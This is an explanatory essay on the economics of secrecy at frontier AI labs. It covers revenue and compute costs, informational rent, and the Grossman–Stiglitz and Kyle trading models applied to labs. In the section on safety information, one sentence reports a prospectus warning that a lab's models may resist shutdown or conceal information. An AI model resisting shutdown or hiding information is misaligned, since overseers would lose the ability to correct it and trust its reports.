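# Why returns from frontier AI capabilities push labs toward secrecy

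## The question and the five things a lab can keep secret

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. At the end of 2026, the best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), and Google (Gemini). All three sell access to their models, and none lets outsiders download its strongest ones.

One economic argument traces this secrecy to cost. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model cannot earn the money back by selling what others can offer just as cheaply. It needs knowledge or abilities that its competitors lack, and it loses that advantage as they catch up. On this view, a lab that promises to be open, or to share the benefits of its work widely, has promised to give away the source of its income. Economists worked out a version of this argument decades ago for investors who pay for research into shares and then trade on it. Whether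 it holds for AI depends on where the labs' money comes from and what they would have to hide.

### What a lab spends

OpenAI spends about two dollars for every dollar it earns. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports revenue of $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, almost three times the figure of a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Growth has since stalled, with annualized revenue (recent sales extended over twelve months) at roughly $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites a projected cash burn of $45 billion for the year. For 2025, Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion, close to half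 of which went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power.

Anthropic comes much nearer to paying its way. It had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter and operating expenses of $17.5 billion, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported from the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public. The operating loss of $567 million followed a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Anthropic blamed mainly the computing power that it had bought at short notice, at prices well above those in its long contracts. (The comparison with OpenAI flatters Anthropic somewhat, since Anthropic counts all the sales it makes through cloud companies and OpenAI counts only its share of some of them.)

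Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, most of it on computing power and infrastructure. According to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, $69.8 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, more than twice what Anthropic took in during the first nine months of that year.

How labs use computing power matters more to the argument than the totals. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on it in the first half of 2026, and Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that most of this went to research and development and an estimated third or less to serving customers. The cost of serving customers rises and falls with sales, and their fees can cover it as it arises. Development costs are incurred before the first sale and are the same whether ten people use the model or a billion. A rival that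 obtained the finished model could break even by charging only the cost of serving it, but the developer could not recover its development costs at that price. The developer therefore needs to charge more than the cost of serving, and it needs something that stops rivals from undercutting it.

### How the money can come back

Nearly all of the returns so far come from selling access. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in $26.3 billion in usage fees, which customers mostly pay by the token (a fragment of text, often a short word or part of one), and $6.9 billion in subscriptions. By Sacra's figures, these two sums make up nearly all of its revenue.

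A lab can also build finished products around its model, though this may put it in competition with its own customers. Spellbook, a contract-review company that had been buying Anthropic's models, moved much of its spending to OpenAI when Anthropic released a version of Claude for lawyers. OpenAI sells cybersecurity tools and, since February 2026, advertising inside ChatGPT. Landymore (2026) noted in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that by August the advertising was on course to bring in $1 billion a year, which is about 2% of the company's annualized revenue.

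Or a lab could use its model to run its own businesses. Abramovitch (2026), in *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, expects this to happen, because cheaper competitors catch up too quickly for fees to cover the cost of training. The essay expects labs to start companies internally, in drug discovery for instance, or to trade on financial markets, where they can profit from good forecasts without factories or customers. Abramovitch puts the trading industry's net revenue at about $200 billion a year. There is little evidence that labs have begun to earn any of it, beyond a rumour that SSI, a smaller lab, trades on its own account, and some work between labs and trading firms. Anthropic has bought Coefficient Bio, which might help it discover drugs, and runs a life-sciences laboratory, but it has disclosed no significant revenue from research.

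Investors will pay now for profits they expect later. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus from two days before its shares began trading, Anthropic offered about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. That would have raised $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees, and the final sale was larger. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company had raised $141 billion before the sale and still held $131 billion. Such funding pays the bills but doesn't recover the cost, and the new shareholders will expect a return from fees, products, in-house businesses or trading.

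OpenAI raised its early money on little more than an expectation of future returns. *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) reported in October 2019 that its chief executive, Sam Altman, expected to need far more than the $1 billion Microsoft had just invested. Earlier that year, Altman had said that OpenAI had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to "figure out a way to generate an investment return". Video Highlight's *StrictlyVC in conversation with Sam Altman, part two (OpenAI)*, a machine-made summary of a 2023 interview, includes the promise in much the same words. A better-known version, "We will create God and then ask it for money", is other people's joke about the remark, although AllMind AI's *OpenAI Has a Business Plan* attributes it to Altman.

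Altman was frank about not having a plan, but he left out a step. The system's advice can earn an unusual return only if other people can't get the same advice. If a thousand companies could ask the same system the same question, they would all rush into the same trade or product and compete the gain away.

### Five objects of secrecy

The most obvious thing a lab might keep from those thousand companies is its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Anyone who has them can run the model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights. Anthropic keeps its weights secret but publishes other things. In November 2026, it released the code for FlashProve, a research prototype that uses cryptography to prove that an answer came from a particular model without revealing that model's weights.

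Methods are the training techniques, data choices and engineering a company uses to make a model. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run and adapt the model without learning from the file how the company made it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that Google has disclosed that AI writes more than a quarter of its new code and that its engineers have an internal assistant, Gemini for Google, but has kept the proprietary data used to train the assistant secret. It also recounts how a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and took information about model design. A company can lose methods in this way even if its weights remain secure.

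A lab can also conceal or advertise how capable its models are. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI announced that it had a model that could perform at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release the model for months. Competitors learned that such a model was possible and roughly when they would face it, but they did not get access to it. A lab can also do the opposite, selling an older model while saying nothing about the stronger one its staff are using.

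Findings are results that a model produces, such as a proof, a molecule or a market forecast. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents, searching biological data for 21 hours, had helped to identify an enzyme system of unknown function. Anthropic published the finding but kept the model's weights secret, as labs also do with proofs. A trading firm, by contrast, would keep its forecast secret until after trading on it, even if anyone could buy the firm's software.

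The last thing a lab can keep secret is safety information, which includes test results, incidents, known weaknesses and safeguards that bear on whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its models may resist shutdown or conceal information. Readers learn something important about Claude from that warning without learning how to build it.

These secrets are worth very different amounts to a competitor. One that obtained the weights would have the current product, and the methods might let it build the next one. News of a capability would mostly help it choose what to work on. A finding can be very valuable the first time it is used and worth little afterwards, as with a forecast that has come true. Much safety information would earn a competitor nothing, though a detailed account of a safeguard or test can reveal some of the lab's methods.

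### Informational rent

Rent, in economics, is income beyond what it takes to keep someone in a line of business. An informational rent is profit above the normal return that a party earns because it knows something others do not. (The theory of contracts uses the phrase more narrowly, for the extra that an employer or a regulator must leave to a better-informed party in order to get the truth out of it.)

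Labs may earn unusual profits for other reasons, and a thought experiment helps to tell them apart. Suppose a lab published tonight everything it knows, weights included, and nothing else about the company changed. Write π₁ for its profit with the secrets and π₀ for its profit without them. The informational rent is the difference:

R = π₁ − π₀

Any unusual profit that survives publication has another source. Monopoly profit comes from being the only seller. With a drug patent, for example, anyone can read the formula, but the law stops them from making the drug. A temporary lead comes from having started earlier, since rivals who read everything on the first day might still need a year to build data centres and win customers. The return on scarce computing power goes to whoever holds the chips, much as rent on city land goes to the landowner, and this would be true even if every model were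 public. In a hypothetical case, a lab earns $10 billion above the normal return and would still earn $4 billion of it after publication, because rivals are short of chips and customers are slow to move. Its informational rent is the remaining $6 billion.

Nobody can run that experiment, and the real accounts mix these sources of return together. The return from scarce computing power is the easiest to see. Anthropic was losing some of it in the third quarter of 2026, when it spent $5 billion on expensive short-term capacity. The return from a lead is harder to classify. Abramovitch estimates that open competitors reach the frontier within six to twelve months by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy part of its ability. If having the weights would have let those competitors match the model overnight, then what the lab earned in those months was informational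 rent, even though it looks like a reward for being early.

### The argument and its loose joint

The case for secrecy can now stand as three premises and a conclusion.

1. Frontier capability is costly, and the developer must recover the cost.
2. The return comes from an advantage that others lack.
3. Use, sale or disclosure spreads the advantage.
4. So the return requires withholding.

The accounts support the first premise, though "must" is somewhat too strong. Investors have funded OpenAI through years of losses, and Google can pay for Gemini out of its other businesses. In May 2026, Abramovitch thought the market would fund about one more round before the labs had to show a profit.

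If "advantage" includes chips, brand and distribution, the second premise is nearly true by definition but doesn't support the conclusion. Google can put Gemini into Search and Android and run it on chips of its own design, and it keeps those advantages even when people know about them. The conclusion about secrecy follows only if the advantage is knowledge and the return is largely informational rent. Much of the dispute is about how much of the return is informational rent.

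Knowledge does leak through use, so the third premise depends on how fast it leaks. A trade moves a price, a public model gives competitors outputs to distil, and a company such as Cursor, which resells frontier models inside a programming tool, can record which answers its users prefer and train its own model on them. A lab can tolerate a leak that is slow enough for it to recover its costs before the advantage is gone. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, price cuts and contract discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue, but revenue still rose by more than $5 billion. If competition forced those cuts, as Nolan suggests it may have, the erosion was real but many times smaller than the growth.

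The conclusion is the least precise part of the argument, because it does not specify what the lab withholds, from whom, or for how long. On a narrow reading, the lab keeps its weights and methods from rivals until it has something better. It could still sell access to a billion people, and it could show test results to a regulator, who won't build a competing model, as long as the regulator keeps them confidential. On a broad reading, the lab also prevents everyone else from using the model for as long as the model gives it an edge. That might be a few days for a trader with a forecast, or indefinitely for a company that uses each model to build the next.

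Anthropic's revenue fits the narrow reading. The company took in $33.2 billion in nine months by letting outsiders use its models, so it has not had to withhold their use to make money. Its plans are more compatible with the broad reading. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as relying on "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and as including a claim that the business will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. AI Frontiers had already asked in 2025 why a lab would give competitors a tool that speeds up their research.

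The choice comes down to a comparison. Let F be the fees from selling the use of a model, after the cost of serving customers. Let V₁ be what the lab earns from its own use when nobody else has the model, and V₂ what it earns from its own use when its customers have it too. Keeping the model in-house pays only if

V₁ − V₂ > F

and in 2026 F was large and visible, while the left-hand side was mostly conjecture.

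## The Grossman–Stiglitz paradox

How much a lab can earn by keeping a model to itself depends partly on how much others learn from watching what it does. Investors who pay for research have the same problem. When they buy a share on good news, they push up its price, which everyone can see. The efficient-markets hypothesis holds that prices always fully reflect all available information. In 1980, the economists Grossman and Stiglitz argued against this in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. If the hypothesis were true, nobody could earn anything from research, so nobody would do any, and prices would have no research to reflect.

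Grossman and Stiglitz resolved the paradox with a model in which prices reveal only part of what informed traders know, so those traders can still earn enough to cover the cost of acquiring the information. With the model, one can calculate how much stays hidden.

### A share, a signal and a random supply

The model has one risky share, and cash that can be taken to earn no interest. The share will pay

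u = θ + ε

where θ is the part that research can discover and ε is the part that nobody can know in advance. Any trader can learn θ by paying a cost c. A fraction λ of traders pay and become informed, and the rest see only the price. All of them dislike risk to the same degree, a, however rich or poor they are (economists call this constant absolute risk aversion), and each is too small to move the price.

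An informed trader buys more shares the further θ lies above the price P, and fewer the more risk remains:

informed demand = (θ − P) / (a·σε²)

Here σε² is the variance of ε. Uninformed traders follow the same rule, but they have to replace θ with their best guess of the payoff and allow for their greater uncertainty. They know from long experience how prices and payoffs are related, so they treat a high price as a sign that θ is high.

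It is an unreliable sign because the supply of shares, x, varies at random and the uninformed can't observe it. When the price rises, informed traders may have good news, or there may just be fewer shares for sale. In a real market, this noise comes from people who trade for reasons unrelated to the share's value, such as selling to buy a house. Grossman and Stiglitz set demand equal to supply and showed that someone who watches the price learns exactly as much as someone who sees

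w = θ − (a·σε²/λ)·(x − average x)

which is θ plus an error caused by the random supply. The error is smaller when more traders are informed, because together they push the price harder. It is also smaller when traders are bolder or the signal leaves less risk, since each informed trader then takes a larger position.

### How many traders buy the signal

Price informativeness, ρ², is the squared correlation between the price and θ. It is 1 if the price reveals θ exactly and 0 if it reveals nothing. Let n be the quality of the signal, meaning the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε, and let m be the variance of the error in w divided by the variance of θ. Then

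m = (a·σε²/λ)² · σx²/σθ²

ρ² = 1/(1 + m)

A trader who buys the signal still faces the variance of ε. A trader who relies on the price faces a variance larger by the factor 1 + nm/(1 + m). With this kind of risk aversion, the signal is worth its cost as long as that factor exceeds e^(2ac). Traders keep switching from one group to the other until both are equally well off, at which point

e^(2ac) = 1 + nm/(1 + m)

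Since m/(1 + m) is the same as 1 − ρ², the equation becomes

ρ² = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

This holds whenever some traders buy the signal and others don't. The variance of the supply does not appear in the result. More noise in the supply makes the signal more valuable at first, but this attracts more informed traders, whose trading makes the price exactly as informative as it was before.

For example, let a = 1, let θ and ε each have variance 1 (so n = 1), and let the supply have variance 0.04. If the signal costs 0.05, e^(0.1) − 1 is about 0.105 and informativeness is about 0.89. That makes m about 0.118, and since m = 0.04/λ² here, about 58% of traders must be informed.

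| Cost of the signal | Traders who buy it | Informativeness of the price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.96 |
| 0.05 | 58% | 0.89 |
| 0.10 | 38% | 0.78 |
| 0.20 | 20% | 0.51 |
| 0.30 | 9% | 0.18 |
| 0.35 | 0% | 0 |

If the signal costs more than about 0.35, nobody buys it, because removing the risk isn't worth that much to anyone. This is true even though traders can learn nothing from the price.

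As long as some traders buy the signal and others don't, the gain from being informed exactly equals the signal's cost, c, because a larger gain would lead more traders to buy it. Informed traders earn this gain from the information that prices don't reveal, and it only covers the cost of their research.

### Why there is no equilibrium without noise

Now suppose that the supply never varies and the signal costs 0.05. If any traders are informed, the price reveals θ exactly. Each knows the price would be just as revealing without their own small contribution, so each stops paying. But if nobody is informed, the price reveals nothing, and somebody will pay 0.05 for a signal worth about 0.35. These are the only two possibilities and neither can last, so the market has no competitive equilibrium.

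Even a little noise restores an equilibrium. If the supply has a variance of 0.0001 and the signal costs 0.20, about 1% of traders buy the signal, and informativeness is 0.51, the same as with far more noise. But there is very little trade. Grossman and Stiglitz suggested that a real market, which costs something to run, would close for lack of business before the noise was gone.

The equilibrium also fails if the signal is perfect, even when there is noise. Traders who face no risk will bet without limit whenever the price differs from θ, and their orders reveal θ.

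### When AI makes information cheaper

In the worked example, cutting the cost of the signal from 0.20 to 0.05 almost triples the number of informed traders and raises informativeness from 0.51 to 0.89. Below a cost of about 0.019, every trader buys the signal, and informativeness stays at 0.96 however cheap the signal becomes. Trade also stops at that point, because everyone knows the same thing. So if AI made forecasts cheap for everyone, no one could earn much from having one.

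AI may also improve the signal without changing its cost. Suppose that research costing 0.20 could explain nine-tenths of the variance in the payoff instead of half, with the total variance unchanged. Informativeness would rise from 0.51 to about 0.95, while the share of informed traders would fall from 20% to about 12%. Informed traders trade more aggressively when their forecast is better, so prices reveal more even though fewer traders are informed.

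Grossman and Stiglitz treated research as buying a fact, but much of AI's work for traders is interpreting facts that are already public. *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026) applies their reasoning to this case. Interpreting news can be expensive even when reading it is free, for example when a company hedges its guidance with legal qualifiers. A language model is then valuable to a trader only if it interprets the news better or more cheaply than competitors' models.

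When investors get better at interpreting public records, prices can even become worse at revealing new facts. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, gives the example of an investor who visits a supplier and discovers strong orders. An investor whose AI has already inferred strong sales from published reports will learn less from the visit and trade less on it, so less of the discovery reaches the price. In one numerical example, the precision with which prices conveyed private news fell by about 16% after advanced AI arrived and the other investors retrained their models. People without advanced AI could still learn more from prices than before, because prices now reflected some of the AI's analysis.

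Shimao also trained neural networks to trade in a simulated market. As more traders adopted the stronger network, the benefit of upgrading to it fell by 44%. This is the Grossman–Stiglitz mechanism applied to computing power, because it is not worth paying to repeat analysis that the price already reflects. The evidence from outside the simulations is weaker. Across 58,807 quarterly company results, adding current market data such as the share price reduced a simple model's forecast errors by 0.60% and a richer model's by 0.14%. This fits the theory, but both effects are small and the test involved forecasts, not trades.

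Cheaper information doesn't necessarily make society better off, though Grossman and Stiglitz left this question open. In the worked example, total spending on the signal rises by almost half as its cost falls from 0.30 to 0.20, because so many more traders buy it. Jackson and Peck (1997), in *Asymmetric Information in a Competitive Market Game*, found that welfare in their model was highest when information was either free or so expensive that nobody bought it. At costs in between, traders spent resources just to gain at each other's expense. This result can change if companies use the asset's price to decide what to build. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026), in *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices*, found that traders may buy too much information or too little, because they ignore both the benefit to others who learn from the price and the harm done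 when errors in their own information move it.

### Noise as a substitute for secrecy

To apply the model to a lab, let θ be something the lab's AI can find out, such as whether a drug trial will succeed, and let c be the lab's cost of finding it out, including a share of the cost of developing the AI. The uninformed are all the people who can see what the lab does next. The model then supports two premises of the argument for secrecy, that someone has to pay for the knowledge and that using the knowledge spreads it to others.

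However, the informed traders withhold only their finding, θ. The uninformed know that informed traders exist, how many there are, how good their signal is and what it costs. A lab in the same position could announce that it had the world's best forecasting model, publish the model's test scores and still profit from a forecast, provided that enough other people were trading for unrelated reasons to hide the forecast in the noise. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a single insider whose orders mix with random ones in this way.

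A lab gains more from noise than the traders in the model do, because few others can enter the lab's business. In the worked example, if a fifth of traders have the signal and nobody else can get it, the signal is worth about 0.20 to each of them. If the variance of the supply quadruples, the signal's value rises to about 0.29, and those traders keep the gain. If others could buy the signal at 0.20, about 41% of traders would become informed, and its value would fall back to 0.20.

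A lab might still gain by hiding what its model can do. Outsiders who don't suspect that anyone has a forecast will attribute a price rise to a shortage of shares and sell into it, which benefits a buyer who does have one. Muendler (2005), in *The Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, points out that if traders don't know how many others are informed, the price may reveal only part of what the informed know. Secrecy about capabilities adds to the protection that noise gives, and a lab has most reason to want it in markets with little noise. Labs have had the opportunity to exploit this. OpenAI finished the initial training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*

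Noise can also hide less when a second security depends on the same θ, because outsiders can compare the two prices. Grossman and Stiglitz argued that the two together could reveal everything that one alone had hidden. A lab that traded both a company's shares and its options might therefore reveal more than one that traded only the shares.

However, prices may hide information even without noise. Breugem (2026), in *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise*, traces the paradox to the assumption that a trader's dislike of risk is the same at every level of wealth. Suppose instead that traders take larger risks as they get richer, and that three equally rich groups have independent evidence about whether a share will pay 1 or 0. In a simple version of Breugem's model, where each group uses only its own evidence, the price is the average of the probabilities they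 assign to a payment of 1. If those probabilities are 90%, 50% and 50%, the price is 0.63, and the combined evidence justifies a probability of 90%. If all three are 63%, the combined evidence justifies only 84%, but the price is the same, so nobody can tell the two cases apart from the price. Breugem's numerical solutions show that some information stays hidden even when traders also learn from the price.

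The comparison with share trading is weakest where labs make most of their money, in selling access. The answers that competitors can distil are the same ones that customers are paying for, so a lab can't hide behind random errors without spoiling the product. (Selling a single piece of information raises a different difficulty, which the economist Kenneth Arrow identified: buyers can't judge it until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay.)

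### When the informed know that they move the price

The paradox also depends on traders believing that their own research doesn't affect the price. A pension saver with a few shares can reasonably believe this, but a lab with a unique forecast can't. If the lab stopped its research, nobody else would put the information into the price, so the lab couldn't save the money and still get the same information from the price.

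Jackson (1991), in *Equilibrium, Price Formation, and the Value of Private Information*, showed that the paradox can disappear when traders know that their orders affect the price. Traders in the model first decide whether to buy information and then state how many shares they would want at each possible price. An equilibrium can then exist in which traders pay for information and the price reveals all of it. Vives (2014), in *On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, notes that this result depends on specific assumptions about the model's parameters. Jackson's result still shows that full revelation and paid research can coexist.

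How far this helps a lab depends on how many others have the same knowledge. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* suggests there may be five, six or seven labs at the frontier. That is far fewer than the model's many tiny traders, but if several labs can make the same forecast, each can leave the research to the others and learn what they found from the price, so part of the paradox returns.

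Timing can also preserve the return on research. Jackson and Peck kept the assumption of an unlimited number of traders, each too small to affect the price, but made them place their orders before they knew the price, as in a sealed-bid auction. The price can then reveal everything, but too late for uninformed traders to use it. They earn less than informed traders, and the difference covers the cost of the information.

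An investor may pay for information even if everyone else gets it at the same time. In Muendler's model, buying a signal effectively reveals it to all investors, but if their number is finite, one of them may still buy it because it helps them decide how much to save. If investors can only choose between shares and bonds, nobody buys it. Similarly, companies that use AI throughout a larger business might gain enough from better models to pay for research that their competitors can also use.

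Vives offers a solution that fits the sale of AI services better. Traders in that model value the same asset differently, as banks do when they bid for cash from a central bank, and each receives a signal that mixes information about the market with information about its own needs. A bank can learn from the price what the others know, but it still has to learn about its own needs. The solution fails when the traders' valuations are too similar. A forecast of a share price is worth much the same to every trader, so the paradox applies fully to it. Someone who asks Claude to find a fault in their own program can't learn the answer from a market price.

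### Why anyone takes the other side

Grossman and Stiglitz asked who would pay for information, while Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, asked whether traders would act on information they got for free. Their no-trade theorem assumes that traders dislike risk, agree on how to interpret evidence and have already made every trade that benefits them all. New private information then gives them no reason to trade, provided it is common knowledge that everyone finds the trade acceptable, meaning that each person knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Each trader can take another's willingness to bet as a warning about what that person knows. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's refusal to join any club that would have him as a member.

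Their own example can be told as a bet on a harvest. Ann would win a dollar from Ben if the harvest is good and pay him a dollar if it is bad. There are five possible weather patterns, with these probabilities:

| Pattern | Good harvest | Bad harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Ann can't tell pattern 1 from 2 or 3 from 4, and Ben can't tell 2 from 3 or 4 from 5. Otherwise, they can tell the patterns apart. Suppose the pattern is 3. Ann knows only that it is 3 or 4, which makes a good harvest twice as likely as a bad one. Ben knows only that it is 2 or 3, which makes a bad harvest twice as likely as a good one, so he and Ann both want to bet.

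But Ben would refuse under pattern 1, because he would know that a good harvest was likely. If Ann knew only that the pattern was 1 or 2, she would therefore infer from Ben's acceptance that it was 2, and she would refuse. Similarly, if Ben knew only that the pattern was 4 or 5, he would refuse, because Ann would accept only under 4, when he would probably lose. So when Ann knows that the pattern is 3 or 4 and Ben accepts, it must be 3, and the harvest is equally likely to be good or bad. If she dislikes risk even slightly, she turns the bet down.

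Milgrom and Stokey concluded that a trader with new information is never "small", because any attempt to profit from it moves the price. They recognized that this left open how information gets into prices if nobody trades on it, and said that the answer required a model of how prices form. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that they removed the need for such a model by assuming that every trader can calculate the right price. Real traders can't do this, and some of them probably bet when the theorem implies they shouldn't.

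The random supply in the Grossman–Stiglitz model avoids the theorem's conclusion because it represents people who aren't betting on the share's value. Someone who sells shares to buy a house may accept a slightly worse price from a better-informed buyer and still be glad to have sold. A lab that trades on its forecasts needs enough people like this on the other side, and other traders would have good reason to refuse its orders if they could recognize them. A lab that sells access doesn't have this problem, because its customers want code written or contracts checked and can gain from the deal however much more the lab knows.

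## What a secret forecast earns when one firm has it and when several do

A lab that trades on its own forecasts has to decide how much to buy, because each share it buys pushes up the price of the next. The traders in the Grossman–Stiglitz model could ignore this because each was too small to affect the price. In 1985, Kyle modeled a single firm that has the secret and knows its trades move the price, and worked out how much it would trade and earn.

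### One firm with a secret

In the model, the informed firm knows v, the eventual value of a share. Noise traders buy or sell a random number of shares, u. Market makers, the dealers who take the other side of everyone's orders, see only the total, so they can't tell who placed which orders. Competition among them keeps the price equal to their best estimate of the share's value, so they break even on average.

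Before trading starts, the market makers expect the share to be worth p₀. The true value differs from this with a standard deviation of σv, and the noise traders' orders have a standard deviation of σu. If the firm orders x shares, the price is

p = p₀ + λ(x + u)

where λ is the amount by which the market makers raise the price for each share of net buying. The firm expects to earn

(v − p₀ − λx)·x

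which is largest when x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). The market makers know that the firm will trade this way, and their price is right on average only if λ = σv/(2σu). The firm's expected profit is then

½·σv·σu

Suppose that σv is $10 and σu is one million shares, so that net buying of a million shares raises the price by $5. If the firm learns that the share is worth $10 more than the market thinks, it orders a million shares, pays $5 more than the old price on average, and makes $5 a share, or $5 million in total. It would make only $3.75 million if it ordered half a million shares, which is too few, or one and a half million, which would push the price too high. Averaged over all the surprises it might learn, its profit is also $5 million.

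The price reveals half of what the firm knows, in the sense that seeing the price halves the variance of v. If noise trading doubles, the firm's trading and profit also double, but the price still reveals half. All of the firm's profit comes from the noise traders, who tend to buy at prices that their own buying has raised. More capital wouldn't increase the firm's profit from the same secret, because the amount of noise trading limits that profit.

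### Several firms with the same secret

If N firms know v, each chooses its order with the others' orders in mind, and each ends up ordering (v − p₀)/(λ(N + 1)) shares. Solving for λ as before gives

total profit = √N/(N + 1) · σv·σu

share of the information revealed = N/(N + 1)

| Firms that know | Profit of all together | Profit of each | Information revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.0 million | $5.0 million | 50% |
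| 2 | $4.7 million | $2.4 million | 67% |
| 5 | $3.7 million | $0.75 million | 83% |
| 10 | $2.9 million | $0.29 million | 91% |
| 100 | $1.0 million | $0.01 million | 99% |

The firms earn less in total because each ignores the harm its buying does to the others. When the share is worth $10 more than expected, a single firm would order one million shares, but two firms order about 1.41 million between them. This larger order raises the price by $6.67, which leaves a gain of only $3.33 per share.

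When a second firm learns the secret forecast, the first loses more than half its profit. Nearly all of that goes to the second firm, so total profit falls by only 6%.

### Trading on the same secret many times

A real firm can spread its orders over a day instead of placing a single order. Kyle showed that a single informed firm earns the most by trading gradually, so that its information enters the price at a constant rate. If it can trade continuously, it earns σv·σu, or $10 million in the example, twice what it earns from a single round.

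Two firms with the same secret can't be so patient, because each knows that the other will use the information first if it waits. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, found that such rivals trade aggressively and reveal most of what they know very quickly. If the day has 100 rounds of trading and the same total amount of noise, two firms in their model reveal more than 99% of the information in the first ten rounds, whereas a single firm would reveal about a tenth of it. The two firms together earn about $1.8 million, while a single firm would earn more than $9 million. As the rounds get closer together, the rivals' profit shrinks towards zero.

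This race depends on the firms knowing the same thing. Vives (2009), in *Price and information dynamics in financial markets*, describes a model by Foster and Viswanathan in which each firm has a different piece of the evidence. A firm that trades hard then reveals more to its rivals than to the market makers, because the rivals can combine what they see with their own evidence. Each firm therefore holds back and waits for the others to trade. Choi and Larsen (2026), in *Existence and convergence of discrete-time Kyle models with multiple insiders*, proved that this model always has an equilibrium, which had been unknown even though economists had studied the model since 1996. Two labs could therefore keep their advantage for longer if their models reach different conclusions from different data than if their models agree.

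Even a firm with no rivals may trade quickly. In Holden and Subrahmanyam (1994), *Risk aversion, imperfect competition, and long-lived information*, a single risk-averse firm uses its information early. Chau and Vayanos (2008), in *Strong-form efficiency with monopolistic insiders*, found that a single insider also reveals information very quickly when new information keeps arriving. A lab whose model produced new forecasts every day would be more like that insider than like Kyle's firm, which has one secret and a deadline.

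### The case for keeping a model in-house to trade

Trading is the main example in Abramovitch's case for in-house use. Some trading strategies already use language models to judge the tone of press releases or analyse earnings reports. Abramovitch expects trading businesses inside AI companies to take over these strategies from traditional firms, and notes that many lab employees used to work at trading firms. A lab that trades for itself also doesn't have to share the gain with a customer.

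Abramovitch claims that the total value of an edge is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. If that were right, two firms in the single-round example would share a total of $2.5 million and five would share $1 million. In Kyle's model they share $4.7 million and $3.7 million, so Abramovitch greatly overstates the loss when there is only one round of trading. With 100 rounds, the arrival of a second firm destroys about four-fifths of the total, which is more than the half that Abramovitch claims. How fast the total shrinks as the edge spreads depends on how often the firms can trade before the secret comes out and how similar their information is.

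The models also support the advice not to sell a forecast. A buyer will pay no more than it expects to make by trading, so a lab that used its forecast and sold it to four trading firms could make at most $3.7 million in total, compared with $5 million if it were the only user. Selling over time also makes a seller compete with itself. Cespa (2006), in *Information Sales and Insider Trading with Long-lived Information*, compares an analyst who sells information repeatedly to a maker of durable goods, whose future sales compete with its present ones. An insider who trades on the information avoids this problem and keeps tighter control over the information.

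But this reasoning applies only to buyers who would make the same trades. A hospital or a software company that pays to use Claude doesn't bid away the profit from anyone's forecast. The lab also has to be the only one with the edge. If five labs have equally good models and all of them trade, each earns $0.75 million in the single-round example and much less if they trade all day. A lab that stopped selling access would lose its fees and still have to compete with the other four.

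Abramovitch gives no source for the rumour that SSI already trades, and a lab may work with a trading firm simply because the firm is a good customer.

### What happens to returns when others learn the method

Academic finance provides a large test of what disclosure costs. Researchers regularly publish ways to predict which shares will do well, which anyone can then use. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) collected 97 such predictors from 80 studies. For most predictors, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares ranked highest and betting against the fifth ranked lowest.

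These strategies returned an average of 0.582% a month in the years the original studies covered. Returns were 26% lower between the end of a study's data and its publication, and 58% lower after publication. The first drop happened before most traders could have read the study, so it mainly reflects luck in the original results. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to traders who learned about the strategy from the publication. They consider this a minimum because some traders will have seen the work before publication.

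Publication therefore reduced the return on these strategies by about a third of its original level, and roughly two-fifths of the original return remained. More remained where the shares were risky or expensive to trade, which would have discouraged imitators. Trading in the affected shares also increased after publication, as one would expect if people were copying the strategies.

Newer strategies seem to fade more. In *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021) found that a strategy's Sharpe ratio (its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of its returns) fell by about five percentage points more for each year later that the strategy was published. This could mean that traders have become faster at copying published work, or that researchers, after testing more and more possible predictors, have published more flukes.

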